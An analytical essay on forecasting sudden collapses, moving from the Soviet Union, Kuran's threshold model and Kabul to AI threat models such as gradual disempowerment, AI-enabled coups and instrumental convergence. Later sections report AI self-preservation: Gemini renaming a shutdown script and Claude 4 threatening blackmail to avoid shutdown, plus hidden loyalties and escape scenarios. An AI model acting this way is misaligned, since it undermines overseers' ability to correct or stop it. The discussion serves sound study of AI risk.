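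## The Soviet collapse and the failure of institutions

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 with its army intact and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. It had not lost a major war to a rival, and no new invention had made its weapons useless. Popper's argument that future inventions cannot be known in advance therefore does not excuse the many forecasters who assumed the country would survive. A dissident in Moscow and a sociologist in the United States had each forecast its fall years earlier, while American intelligence agencies, which watched the country far more closely, were less sure it would fall.

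### Amalrik's war and Collins's map

Andrei Amalrik had served time in Siberia for "anti-Soviet" writing before he wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* Goble (2009), in *Amalrik’s 1969 Predictions about the USSR Apply to Russia Now, Analyst Says*, dates the essay to the second quarter of 1969. Amalrik thought the Soviet government wanted only to preserve itself and was too rigid to reform. He predicted that war with China would exhaust it and that the non-Russian peoples would then break away. Reeve, in *New Notes from Underground*, says Amalrik expected full-scale guerrilla war with China by 1980 and the end of the empire by 1985.

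The war with China that Amalrik predicted never came. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in March 1969, just before he wrote, and he seems to have extrapolated from the news. But nationalists in the Baltic republics, the Caucasus and Ukraine did help to break up the country, as he had predicted. He was also right that the state could not survive a severe strain, though the strain came from Gorbachev's reforms, which allowed people to complain and then to vote.

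He also doubted that democracy would follow. In passages reprinted in *Russians and Freedom* (Amalrik, 1970), he wrote that Russians found self-government and personal freedom almost incomprehensible. Russians elected a president in June 1991, which counts against his view, though their democracy did not last.

Amalrik's date was wrong even under the generous 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, which gives a forecast made 15 years ahead a margin of four and a half years, in this case until 1988. He had no evidence for the year, which he took from George Orwell's novel. A prisoner whose recollection appears on a page from Northern Virginia Community College says that in 1984 his KGB jailers teased him about the forecast, pointing out that Amalrik was dead and the USSR was still standing.

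Randall Collins, an American sociologist, reached the same conclusion from geography. In *re: collapse*, a message to a sociologists' mailing list, Sanderson (1995) says that Collins wrote his essay around 1980 and first published it in a 1986 book. Collins argued that states tend to expand if they have more people and resources than their neighbours and lie at the edge of a region, where fewer enemies can reach them. The blogger Ian Welsh gives early Russia, on the edge of Europe, as an example. Expansion eventually uses up both advantages, because a large empire has rivals on several sides and must pay to hold them all off. Another message to the list, *On collapse of USSR*, adds that in Collins's theory a lost foreign war makes an overextended government look illegitimate at home. Collins thought the United States avoided this after Vietnam because its economy was much stronger.

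Collins named no year and was thinking in decades. The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989 without winning, and the Eastern European empire fell the same year, so events fit the theory quite well. The forecast was also bold, since specialists on the Soviet Union reportedly thought he was "nuts". But Sanderson suspected it might have been luck, and a single success can't rule that out. A proper test of the theory would list every state that was overextended in Collins's sense and count how many survived. The theory also does not explain why Soviet leaders let Eastern Europe go without a fight, when they had sent tanks to Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968.

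### What the intelligence agencies expected

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted to abolish the CIA and regularly cited its failure to predict the Soviet collapse. *The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, argues that the intelligence agencies warned of a weakening economy throughout the 1980s, and later of Gorbachev's fall and the country's break-up. *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (MacEachin 1996) quotes reviewers who could not see how anyone had found a booming economy in the annual reports the CIA had issued since 1975. MacEachin had run the agency's Soviet office for much of the 1980s, so he was defending his own work. Some émigré economists had argued all along that the CIA's figures overstated Soviet output.

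The titles of the main estimates, listed in CIA's *At Cold War's End*, show that the agencies became more worried. The December 1988 estimate concerned "the challenges ahead" for Gorbachev's economic programmes. The November 1989 estimate, *The Soviet System in Crisis*, covered the next two years. The November 1990 estimate, *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, covered only the next year.

In the 1989 estimate, most agencies expected Gorbachev to stay in power for the two years it covered, while the CIA's own analysts expected more upheaval. The majority was technically right by a few weeks, since Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991. But by that November, most of the republics had declared independence and the Communist Party was illegal in Russia. The 1990 estimate gave about even odds that conditions would keep getting worse without descending into anarchy. It gave anarchy, a military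 takeover and a real improvement no more than a one in five chance each.

The agencies judged the economy and the direction of events well, but they were much worse at judging how soon the Soviet state might disappear, which mattered more to the governments they served.

### Kuran's explanation

In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, the economist Timur Kuran published a theory of why revolutions come as a surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) begins with examples of misjudgement. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found him very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Bloch,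 by contrast, had forecast revolution in wartime, though he thought Russia safer than most countries.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means hiding what one really wants because honesty is costly. Each person in the model has a private preference x, from 0 for a contented supporter of the government to 1 for a convinced opponent. People gain something from being honest, and something from standing with a large group. Let S be the share of the population that someone expects to oppose the government openly. If both benefits rise in the simplest possible way, opposing the government is worth S + x and supporting it is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person joins the opposition when

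S + x ≥ (1 − S) + (1 − x), or S ≥ 1 − x.

So someone with a private preference of 0.8 stays quiet until a fifth of the population is protesting. That share is the person's threshold, a concept Mark Granovetter set out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

Ten people are enough to show what follows. Suppose their thresholds, in per cent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

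The first person protests alone, which makes 10%. Nobody else will join at 10%, so the protest stops at one.

Suppose an official insults the second person, lowering that person's threshold from 20 to 10. The second person joins, which raises turnout to 20%, enough for the third to join. Turnout is then 30%, so the fourth joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only the loyalist with a threshold of 100 stays home. But if the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same insult would have produced a protest of two.

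Before the insult, all these societies look identical, with one person protesting and nine apparently content. The nine don't know one another's thresholds either, so they can't predict what they will do together. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989 and concluded that such events will keep surprising the world. Early in 1990, Kuran had a question added to an East German opinion survey, and about three-quarters of respondents said the revolution had surprised them completely.

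### Does the theory forecast anything?

Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so a follower of Kuran can explain a government's fall by saying that the thresholds were close together, and its survival by saying that there was a gap. Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* concludes from a similar example that any repressive regime whose citizens have grievances might suddenly tumble. That was true of East Germany in 1989, but it is equally true of North Korea, where one family has ruled since the 1940s. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have used related models to study booing audiences, crime sprees and failed share offerings. A theory that can explain so many things after they happen may be of little use in predicting them. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, complains that popular talk of a "Twitter Revolution" in the Arab world left out important parts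 of Granovetter's model.

Kuran's theory does make one testable claim, which is that people will admit to more opposition in private than in public, and that the gap will be widest where dissent is riskiest. If a mass uprising toppled a repressive government that most people sincerely supported, according to reliable secret polls, the theory would be wrong about that case. In June 1989 Poles could vote against Communist candidates in secret, and the opposition won 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. Czechoslovakia's government polled its citizens but told researchers not to share the results even with friends. Anyone with access to such evidence could have learned that a government was fragile, though not when it would fall.

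That kind of knowledge supports a yearly probability better than a date. Suppose a fragile government has a 3% chance of falling in any one year. The chance that it falls within 15 years is

1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 37%,

and within 22 years it is about 49%. With odds like these, Amalrik would have had good reason to warn in 1969 that the Soviet Union might not last, but no reason to choose 1984.

### Kabul, August 2021

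American officials knew that the Afghan government was fragile. In April 2021 the intelligence agencies warned in their annual assessment that it would struggle to hold off the Taliban without foreign support. In June newspapers reported an official estimate that the government might fall six to twelve months after the Americans left. But on 8 July President Biden said that Afghanistan had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban, and called it "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. By 11 August officials were telling reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days. It fell on 15 August, nine days after the first provincial capital.

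The forecast that Kabul could fall "within 90 days" was literally correct, but a government that plans an evacuation around 90 days is not ready to carry it out in four days. Officials kept shortening their estimates, and the collapse still came sooner than they expected. They had counted soldiers and equipment, but the outcome depended on how many soldiers expected the others to fight. Once some commanders made deals with the Taliban, holding out became pointless for the rest.

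The fall of Kabul supports only part of Kuran's theory. Many Afghan soldiers had no secret wish for Taliban rule, so hidden preferences explain little. An older model by Gordon Tullock, which Kuran contrasts with his own, fits better. In it, people join whichever side offers them more, whatever they privately want. But in both models, an institution can look solid until its members stop expecting one another to defend it.

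### Gradual disempowerment

Two AI threat models from 2025 describe what could happen if machines replaced the people institutions depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling. It argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because nothing works without them. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't, and institutions will have less and less reason to give people what they want.

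Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", whose governments get their money from oil and can ignore their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway does not show what would happen if nobody needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing them out would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay rich but lose influence, while in the severe version they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

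The argument doesn't depend on a particular device or date, and it would hold whether progress was fast or slow, but it does rest on technical assumptions. One is that AI will replace people in nearly all mental work, including supervising AI, and will replace police and soldiers too. Otherwise some people would keep the power to refuse. Another is that people using AI cannot keep up with AI working alone. An invention could make that false, as radar did with Baldwin's unstated premise. Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues propose such an invention, AI "delegates" that could faithfully represent a person's interests at machine speed, but nobody knows whether they can be built.

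The main criticism is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that every feedback loop in the account makes matters worse and none counteracts the decline. Given how people have responded to earlier technologies, he finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and different responses from different countries. He thinks the worst disruption may come from what people do because they expect powerful AI, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

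Jedlička's criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI surveillance would let states break up protests early. But those answers mostly concern a late stage, when people have already lost much of their leverage. The criticism is stronger for the earlier years, when workers can still strike and voters can still remove governments. The American government's interventions in the release of AI models in 2026 are an early sign that institutions do push back. However, Jedlička gives no probabilities for his alternatives, so his account is as hard to test as Kuran's.

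### AI-enabled coups

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if nobody could refuse. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that a coup becomes credible when nobody is seen to oppose it. Historically, a few battalions have been enough if the rest of the army did not intervene.

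Davidson and his co-authors think advanced AI could help a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company in three ways:

- AI systems that openly obey one person could replace soldiers and officials.
- Developers could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems would then build into their successors until some of them were running military equipment.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into an army's computers.

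Kuran's example shows why replacing soldiers with machines matters so much. In the version where nine people end up protesting, replacing the third person with a machine that never changes sides would stop the protest at two, because the fourth person is waiting for a third protester. Real crowds are much larger and less sensitive to the loss of one person, but the same kind of effect applies. Kuran also gives a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region, and soldiers are the people a coup leader would most want to replace.

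This threat model depends on more specific technology than gradual disempowerment does. AI has to outdo the best human experts in fields such as cyberattack and military planning. AI systems that are openly loyal to a plotter are of little use unless armies also give machines control of real force, and hidden loyalty works only if inspectors cannot find it. A reliable test for hidden loyalties would block that route but not the other two. The technology could also work against the plotters. Soldiers differ in how readily they switch sides, but copies of one AI system share the same flaws, so a single hacker might turn them all at once and make such an army collapse even faster than the Afghan one.

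Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and to stop any one person from controlling them. The most serious criticism of their work is that the people best placed to carry out a coup are often the ones who would have to accept these limits, and could remove some of them on the way to power. Davidson and his co-authors concede this, but reply that some safeguards can only be undone by several parties, and that a leader who has no clear opportunity may never try. Fear of a coup could also encourage one, if a leader puts allies in charge of AI before an opponent does.

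Davidson argued that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would deserve attention because so few people work on it. Some readers replied that a human dictator might end the race to build AI and so prevent the worse outcome. That would work only if the dictator could keep control of the AI systems that carried out the coup. By replacing human soldiers with those systems, the dictator would have removed the people who could have stopped the systems from taking power for themselves.

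## Arguments about AI written before language models

The fear that AI systems might take power for themselves predates any system capable of trying. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless it was designed very carefully. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He said the same pressures would act on a system whether it used neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

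If he was right, the argument should also hold for kinds of AI that nobody had invented in 2008. Language models are the obvious test. They learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to follow instructions. Hardly anyone who wrote about AI catastrophe before about 2018 expected the first widely useful AI systems to work this way.

### The chess robot and the digits of pi

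Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. In outline, the argument then runs as follows:

1. Better software would help the system with its goal from then on, so it will try to improve itself.
2. It will try to make its preferences consistent. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources travelling in circles. An agent that nobody can exploit in such ways must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score, which economists call a utility function.
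3. It will protect this utility function, because a future version with other goals would not pursue the present ones.
4. It will protect itself, because a robot that is switched off plays no more chess.
5. It will gather energy, matter and other resources, because they help with almost any goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into two theses, which became famous through his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a brilliant system might have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not establish how easy any particular combination would be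 to build.

His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things would help an agent with a wide range of final goals. He listed five: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a system with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

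Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would pursue the five goals, but that nobody could foresee its specific actions, which might even exploit undiscovered physics. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of forecast, because the forecast does not describe any future discovery.

Neither thesis makes a catastrophe likely without further premises. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the 2014 book's argument, lists one such premise, that a superintelligence grown from a "seed" could bring all the earth's resources under its control. The book concludes that human extinction is "a plausible default outcome" of such rapid growth.

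Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, examined Omohundro's argument about AI drives before there were language models to test it on. They thought it nearly certain that AI systems could develop these drives, but they thought more assumptions were needed to show that most of them would. People are intelligent, yet many turn down powerful careers and few work hard at becoming more rational. A reader replied that people have short lives and learn slowly, so their lack of ambition is weak evidence about machines. The pressure towards consistency may also be weak, because an exploitable system loses little if others rarely exploit it. General claims about utility maximizers mostly hold for those with simple goals, and language models have made the assumption of simple goals much more doubtful.

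### What the older writers missed

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led some people who worked on AI risk to re-examine their earlier expectations. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor described several things he had failed to foresee but thought he could have.

Early discussions spent a lot of effort on "boxing", or keeping a superhuman AI on a sealed computer, and on whether the AI could talk or hack its way out. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and sold them to the public while the models were still fairly weak. Releasing models was already normal by the time anyone had to ask whether a new one was too dangerous to release. Gloor also did not expect ordinary people to try a capable chatbot long before AI could transform the world, or realize how much easier this would make it to ask governments for action.

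He thinks forecasters make such mistakes when they follow one measure closely and forget that people will react as it changes. He did this with Covid, overestimating the effect of lockdowns because he did not consider that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay home anyway. He suggests writing out detailed scenarios, since anyone who describes a city full of dying people will notice that its restaurants should not be busy. A scenario can help in this way even if its exact sequence of events has almost no chance of happening.

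Some people had foreseen part of this. Kaj Sotala replied to Gloor that he and Roman Yampolskiy had written in 2015 about the financial incentive to deploy increasingly capable systems, and had argued that boxing would therefore be of limited use. In 2018 Sotala had drawn a diagram in which escape from a box was only one of several ways for an AI to get out, and did not matter if its owners released it. Another reader had bought the book containing the diagram but never noticed it in chapter 22. Sotala admitted that he had not foreseen how companies would release models, because that depended on general-purpose models that did not yet exist. He and Yampolskiy had got the main point right by reasoning from incentives, without anticipating the invention, much as Crookes had with nitrogen, but few people noticed.

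Another reply was that people had imagined brilliant AI and overlooked AI that was mediocre but extremely cheap. This seems less apt now that AI proves famous theorems, but the oversight it describes resembles that of forecasters who pictured armed drones and did not foresee how cheap they would be.

Progress was also more gradual than many had expected. Language models improved over several generations, and the public could try most of them. Gloor warns that this does not guarantee that progress will stay gradual. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, still uses Go as an example of a sudden jump. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

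The biggest surprise was probably how early AI systems came to understand ordinary instructions. Bostrom had thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. With language models, nearly the opposite happened. They learned from human writing a good working knowledge of what people mean and want, while developers still have no reliable way to give them one fixed goal. MIRI now plays down the old worry that a superintelligence would carry out a request too literally, arguing that nobody is close to being able to make one carry out any particular request.

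Training AI systems on human writing does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could have any goal. A system may know what people want without caring about it, and MIRI notes that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. But such training makes the thesis a poorer guide to the danger, because knowing that any goal is possible does little to help us predict which goals a system will get from human writing.

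Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls another of Bostrom's examples. In *Superintelligence*, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, and the AI turns the solar system into computers to help. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude did not need resources on the scale Bostrom described, but this does not refute instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's AI had no goal except the proof, while Claude was helping a person with a task. The result does show that a system can reach this level of mathematics without being anything like the AI in the example.

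Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was still alarmed and called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks he may be right, but adds that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In either case, the proof is evidence of what AI can do, but only weak evidence of what it would do if left to itself.

### Do trained systems resist shutdown?

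A simple model shows what Omohundro's fourth step leaves out. Suppose that finishing a task is worth T to a system, that obeying a request to shut down is worth W, and that obeying means losing the task with probability p. The system does better to obey when

W > p × T.

A system that places no value on obedience will resist shutdown whenever it threatens the task, but it won't resist if its developers have made it value obedience more than any task. Instrumental convergence explains why having a task gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, but not how much the system values obedience.

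Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar criticism, arguing that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can conflict with staying switched on. He examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under six conditions an agent will reliably stop anyone from pressing its off button if it expects to do better by running. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. In the simple model, this amounts to setting W to zero. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a system about to cause one might have further reasons to accept shutdown.

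Experiments can test whether W is large enough in practice. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes one from 2025, which adapted a test by the non-profit Palisade Research. The company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch maths problems one at a time with a command, and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next use of the command would shut the model down. If Gemini used the command again as instructed, it could never submit its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted anything other than immediate use of the command as a failure to comply.

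| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

The strict scoring makes the 7% look worse than it is, since many of the failures were early submissions or attempts to save work. But in some runs, even after the warning, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

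The researchers then read Gemini's written reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, the reasoning always cited a need to finish the task or at least keep its progress. It also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini had been unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test provides no strong evidence of a drive to survive. The clearer wording also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in all 500 runs of each.

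A reader objected that Gemini had reasoned as the theory says it should. It saw that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed this. Developers can forbid shutdown resistance in a prompt, but they can't list every other harmful shortcut. The reply was that the experiment shows only a model protecting one particular task, which is different from having learned in training to protect itself whatever the task.

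The objection is right about the theory, which never required a survival instinct. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and here an explicit instruction counteracted it. So the experiment supports the modest claim that a system with a task may treat shutdown as an obstacle, but gives much less support to the claim that such behaviour will be hard to prevent, at least in the models of 2025. A perfect score does not settle how hard it is to prevent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of complying in 1,000 runs in a row (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and would fail to comply with about 3,000 of a million shutdown requests.

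Tests like this also involve no serious harm, and Thorstad thinks a maths exercise is a long way from a system that resists shutdown while causing a catastrophe. He mentions a more troubling case from 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails and then threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. But this was a single threat in a fictional office, and neither experiment shows a system gathering money, computers or influence over time, as the theory predicts more capable systems would.

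### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, restated the old argument with language models in mind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish easy calls from hard calls, and they think nobody can say when AI will become smarter than people or what will happen before then. But they consider it an easy call that such an AI, if anyone builds it with present methods, will kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development.

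Plenty of evidence shows that timing is hard to predict. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July of that year. Williams reports that in 2026 superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

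If Anyone Builds It compares forecasting AI catastrophe to Leo Szilard's position in 1939, when he could warn the American government about atomic bombs but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. The comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than it seems to, because Szilard had nearly given up on the chain reaction until other people split uranium and measured what came out, and nobody has yet made comparable measurements of a superintelligence.

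MIRI reaches its conclusion in three main steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability, because computers are faster than brains and easier to enlarge and redesign.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals tenaciously, because solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal past every obstacle.
3. Its goals will be the wrong ones, because developers train for behaviour they can observe and cannot check what the training has produced inside.

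People who tried to change or switch off such a system would then be obstacles to it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the losing side to be beaten by technology it could not have imagined, so they see no need to name the weapon. This is consistent with Popper, and it has happened to peoples who met guns for the first time. But their forecast cannot be checked the way Crookes's Niagara plan could, because it gives no figures to test. In the First World War, each side soon matched the other's new weapons, but this offers only limited comfort because both sides were equally intelligent.

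### What chess can show

Chess is the usual illustration of an easy call. No human player can predict the moves of Stockfish, the leading chess program, but every human player can predict the result. Chess ratings make this precise. In the Elo system, if one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game (counting a draw as half) is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 800 points this gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99.

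The formula assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A small handicap may not change the result. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of another program, Komodo, which beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. But an amateur who started with an extra queen lost only one of ten games against Stockfish. Suppose this player was rated 1,800 points below the program. With equal pieces, the expected score would have been about 0.00003 per game. The amateur scored 90%, which the formula gives for a player rated 380 points above the opponent, so the queen was worth roughly 2,200 points.

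At the start of a conflict with AI, people would control nearly all the power stations, factories and armies. One reader of Gloor's post argued on these grounds that the first AI systems slightly smarter than people would be fairly safe, because they would need people to maintain their hardware and people could unplug them. Others answered that such a system might escape and earn money, or stay inside the company and interfere with the training of its successor. People's advantage is also less secure than having extra pieces in chess, because people can be bribed or persuaded to change sides, and governments would give up some of the advantage by putting AI in charge of their weapons.

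Chess players know all the rules, but in a real conflict the more intelligent side might find moves that its opponents do not know exist, which would make its advantage larger than the rating suggests. But it could not work out everything by thought alone, because some experiments take months and some results depend on luck. If chance decided half of all games, the stronger player's expected score would fall from 0.99 to about 0.75. Superhuman players can also have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White, although a person can see that it is a draw because White has no way to use its extra pieces.

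The analogy is weakest on the question of aims. Programmers built Stockfish to win, so nobody has to ask whether it wants to. For a superintelligence that somebody has already built, the calculation has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that its aims conflict with human survival × chance that it wins if they do.

If we accept a 99% chance of winning, the chance of a conflict must be at least 91% to reach MIRI's 90%. Chess provides no evidence about the chance of a conflict, and Thorstad and Google DeepMind's researchers give reasons to doubt that it is so high.

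### Can anything refute the argument?

Critics complain that nothing could refute MIRI's forecast before it came true. If today's models misbehave, that seems to confirm the forecast, and if they behave well, its supporters can answer that the models are not yet superintelligent.

Yudkowsky replies that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. This is true of radioactive decay. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. However, physicists know this because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and they can use the same law to predict that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Astronomers who expect an asteroid to hit the earth can likewise say where it will be next week. It is fair to expect a theory about superintelligence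 to make near-term predictions too.

Yudkowsky has made at least one such prediction. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a question they disagreed on and settled on whether AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, while Christiano's estimates ranged from under 4% to 8%. Yudkowsky had therefore considered the eventual gold medal at least two to four times as likely as Christiano had, which is modest evidence for his view. But the disagreement was about the speed of progress, so the result isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone.

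Parts of the argument that concern motives can also be tested. MIRI expects AI systems to become more stubborn about their goals as they get better at long tasks. If systems that can run a large project for months still let people redirect them, even without explicit instructions to do so, the second step of its argument will look much weaker. MIRI also expects more capable systems to become better at deceiving the people who test them, which could explain the good behaviour. But if its supporters give this explanation every time a system behaves well, they can't fairly count bad behaviour as confirmation.

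### Byrnes and the next kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks many people have drawn the wrong lesson from language models. His two *Foom & Doom* essays, from June 2025, argue that someone will probably invent another kind of AI, one that learns more like a human brain, and that it will overtake language models. His main evidence is that human brains invented language, science and industry without an earlier civilization's writings to imitate. He expects the new kind of AI to need far less computing power than language models do, and thinks it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research.

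If Byrnes is right, much of the reassuring evidence about language models will stop being relevant. He thinks these models behave in fairly human ways largely because they imitate human writing. A system that learned mainly by pursuing rewards would lack that starting point and be closer to Omohundro's chess robot. Its developers would have to design a reward that made it care about people, and Byrnes believes nobody knows how.

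The brain proves that this kind of learning is possible, just as birds proved that flight was, but not that a machine version would be cheap or would improve so quickly. Those are separate claims, and either could be false. The Riemann proof also makes it harder to believe that language models are near their limits, though Byrnes could accept that they will improve a good deal and still expect something better to replace them. Language models might help to invent that replacement, in which case the large AI companies would probably have it first, and the small, obscure project that Byrnes worries about would be less likely.

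Byrnes cannot fully describe the missing algorithm without inventing it, and if he did invent it, he would have good reason not to publish it. But researchers can already ask which safety methods would fail if he is right. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers found out why Gemini resisted shutdown by reading the reasoning it had written in English, a method that would not work on a system that did not reason in words.

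## AI 2027 and other detailed scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed forecast published two months before Byrnes wrote about an algorithm he could not describe. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable software agents in mid-2025 to a superintelligence a few years later. Its five writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the draft into a story.

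### How they wrote it

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow from it, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They used a separate timelines model to estimate when AI could replace OpenBrain's programmers.

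In the story, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026. China nationalizes its AI research that summer. By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the speed of research, and in February Chinese spies steal it. Over the rest of 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing people at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the first, OpenBrain continues and its AI later kills nearly everyone. In the second, the company pauses to make its AI's reasoning readable to people, and humanity survives.

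Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending either ending. They called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They trusted their account of 2025 and 2026 much more than the rest, and thought the changes they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

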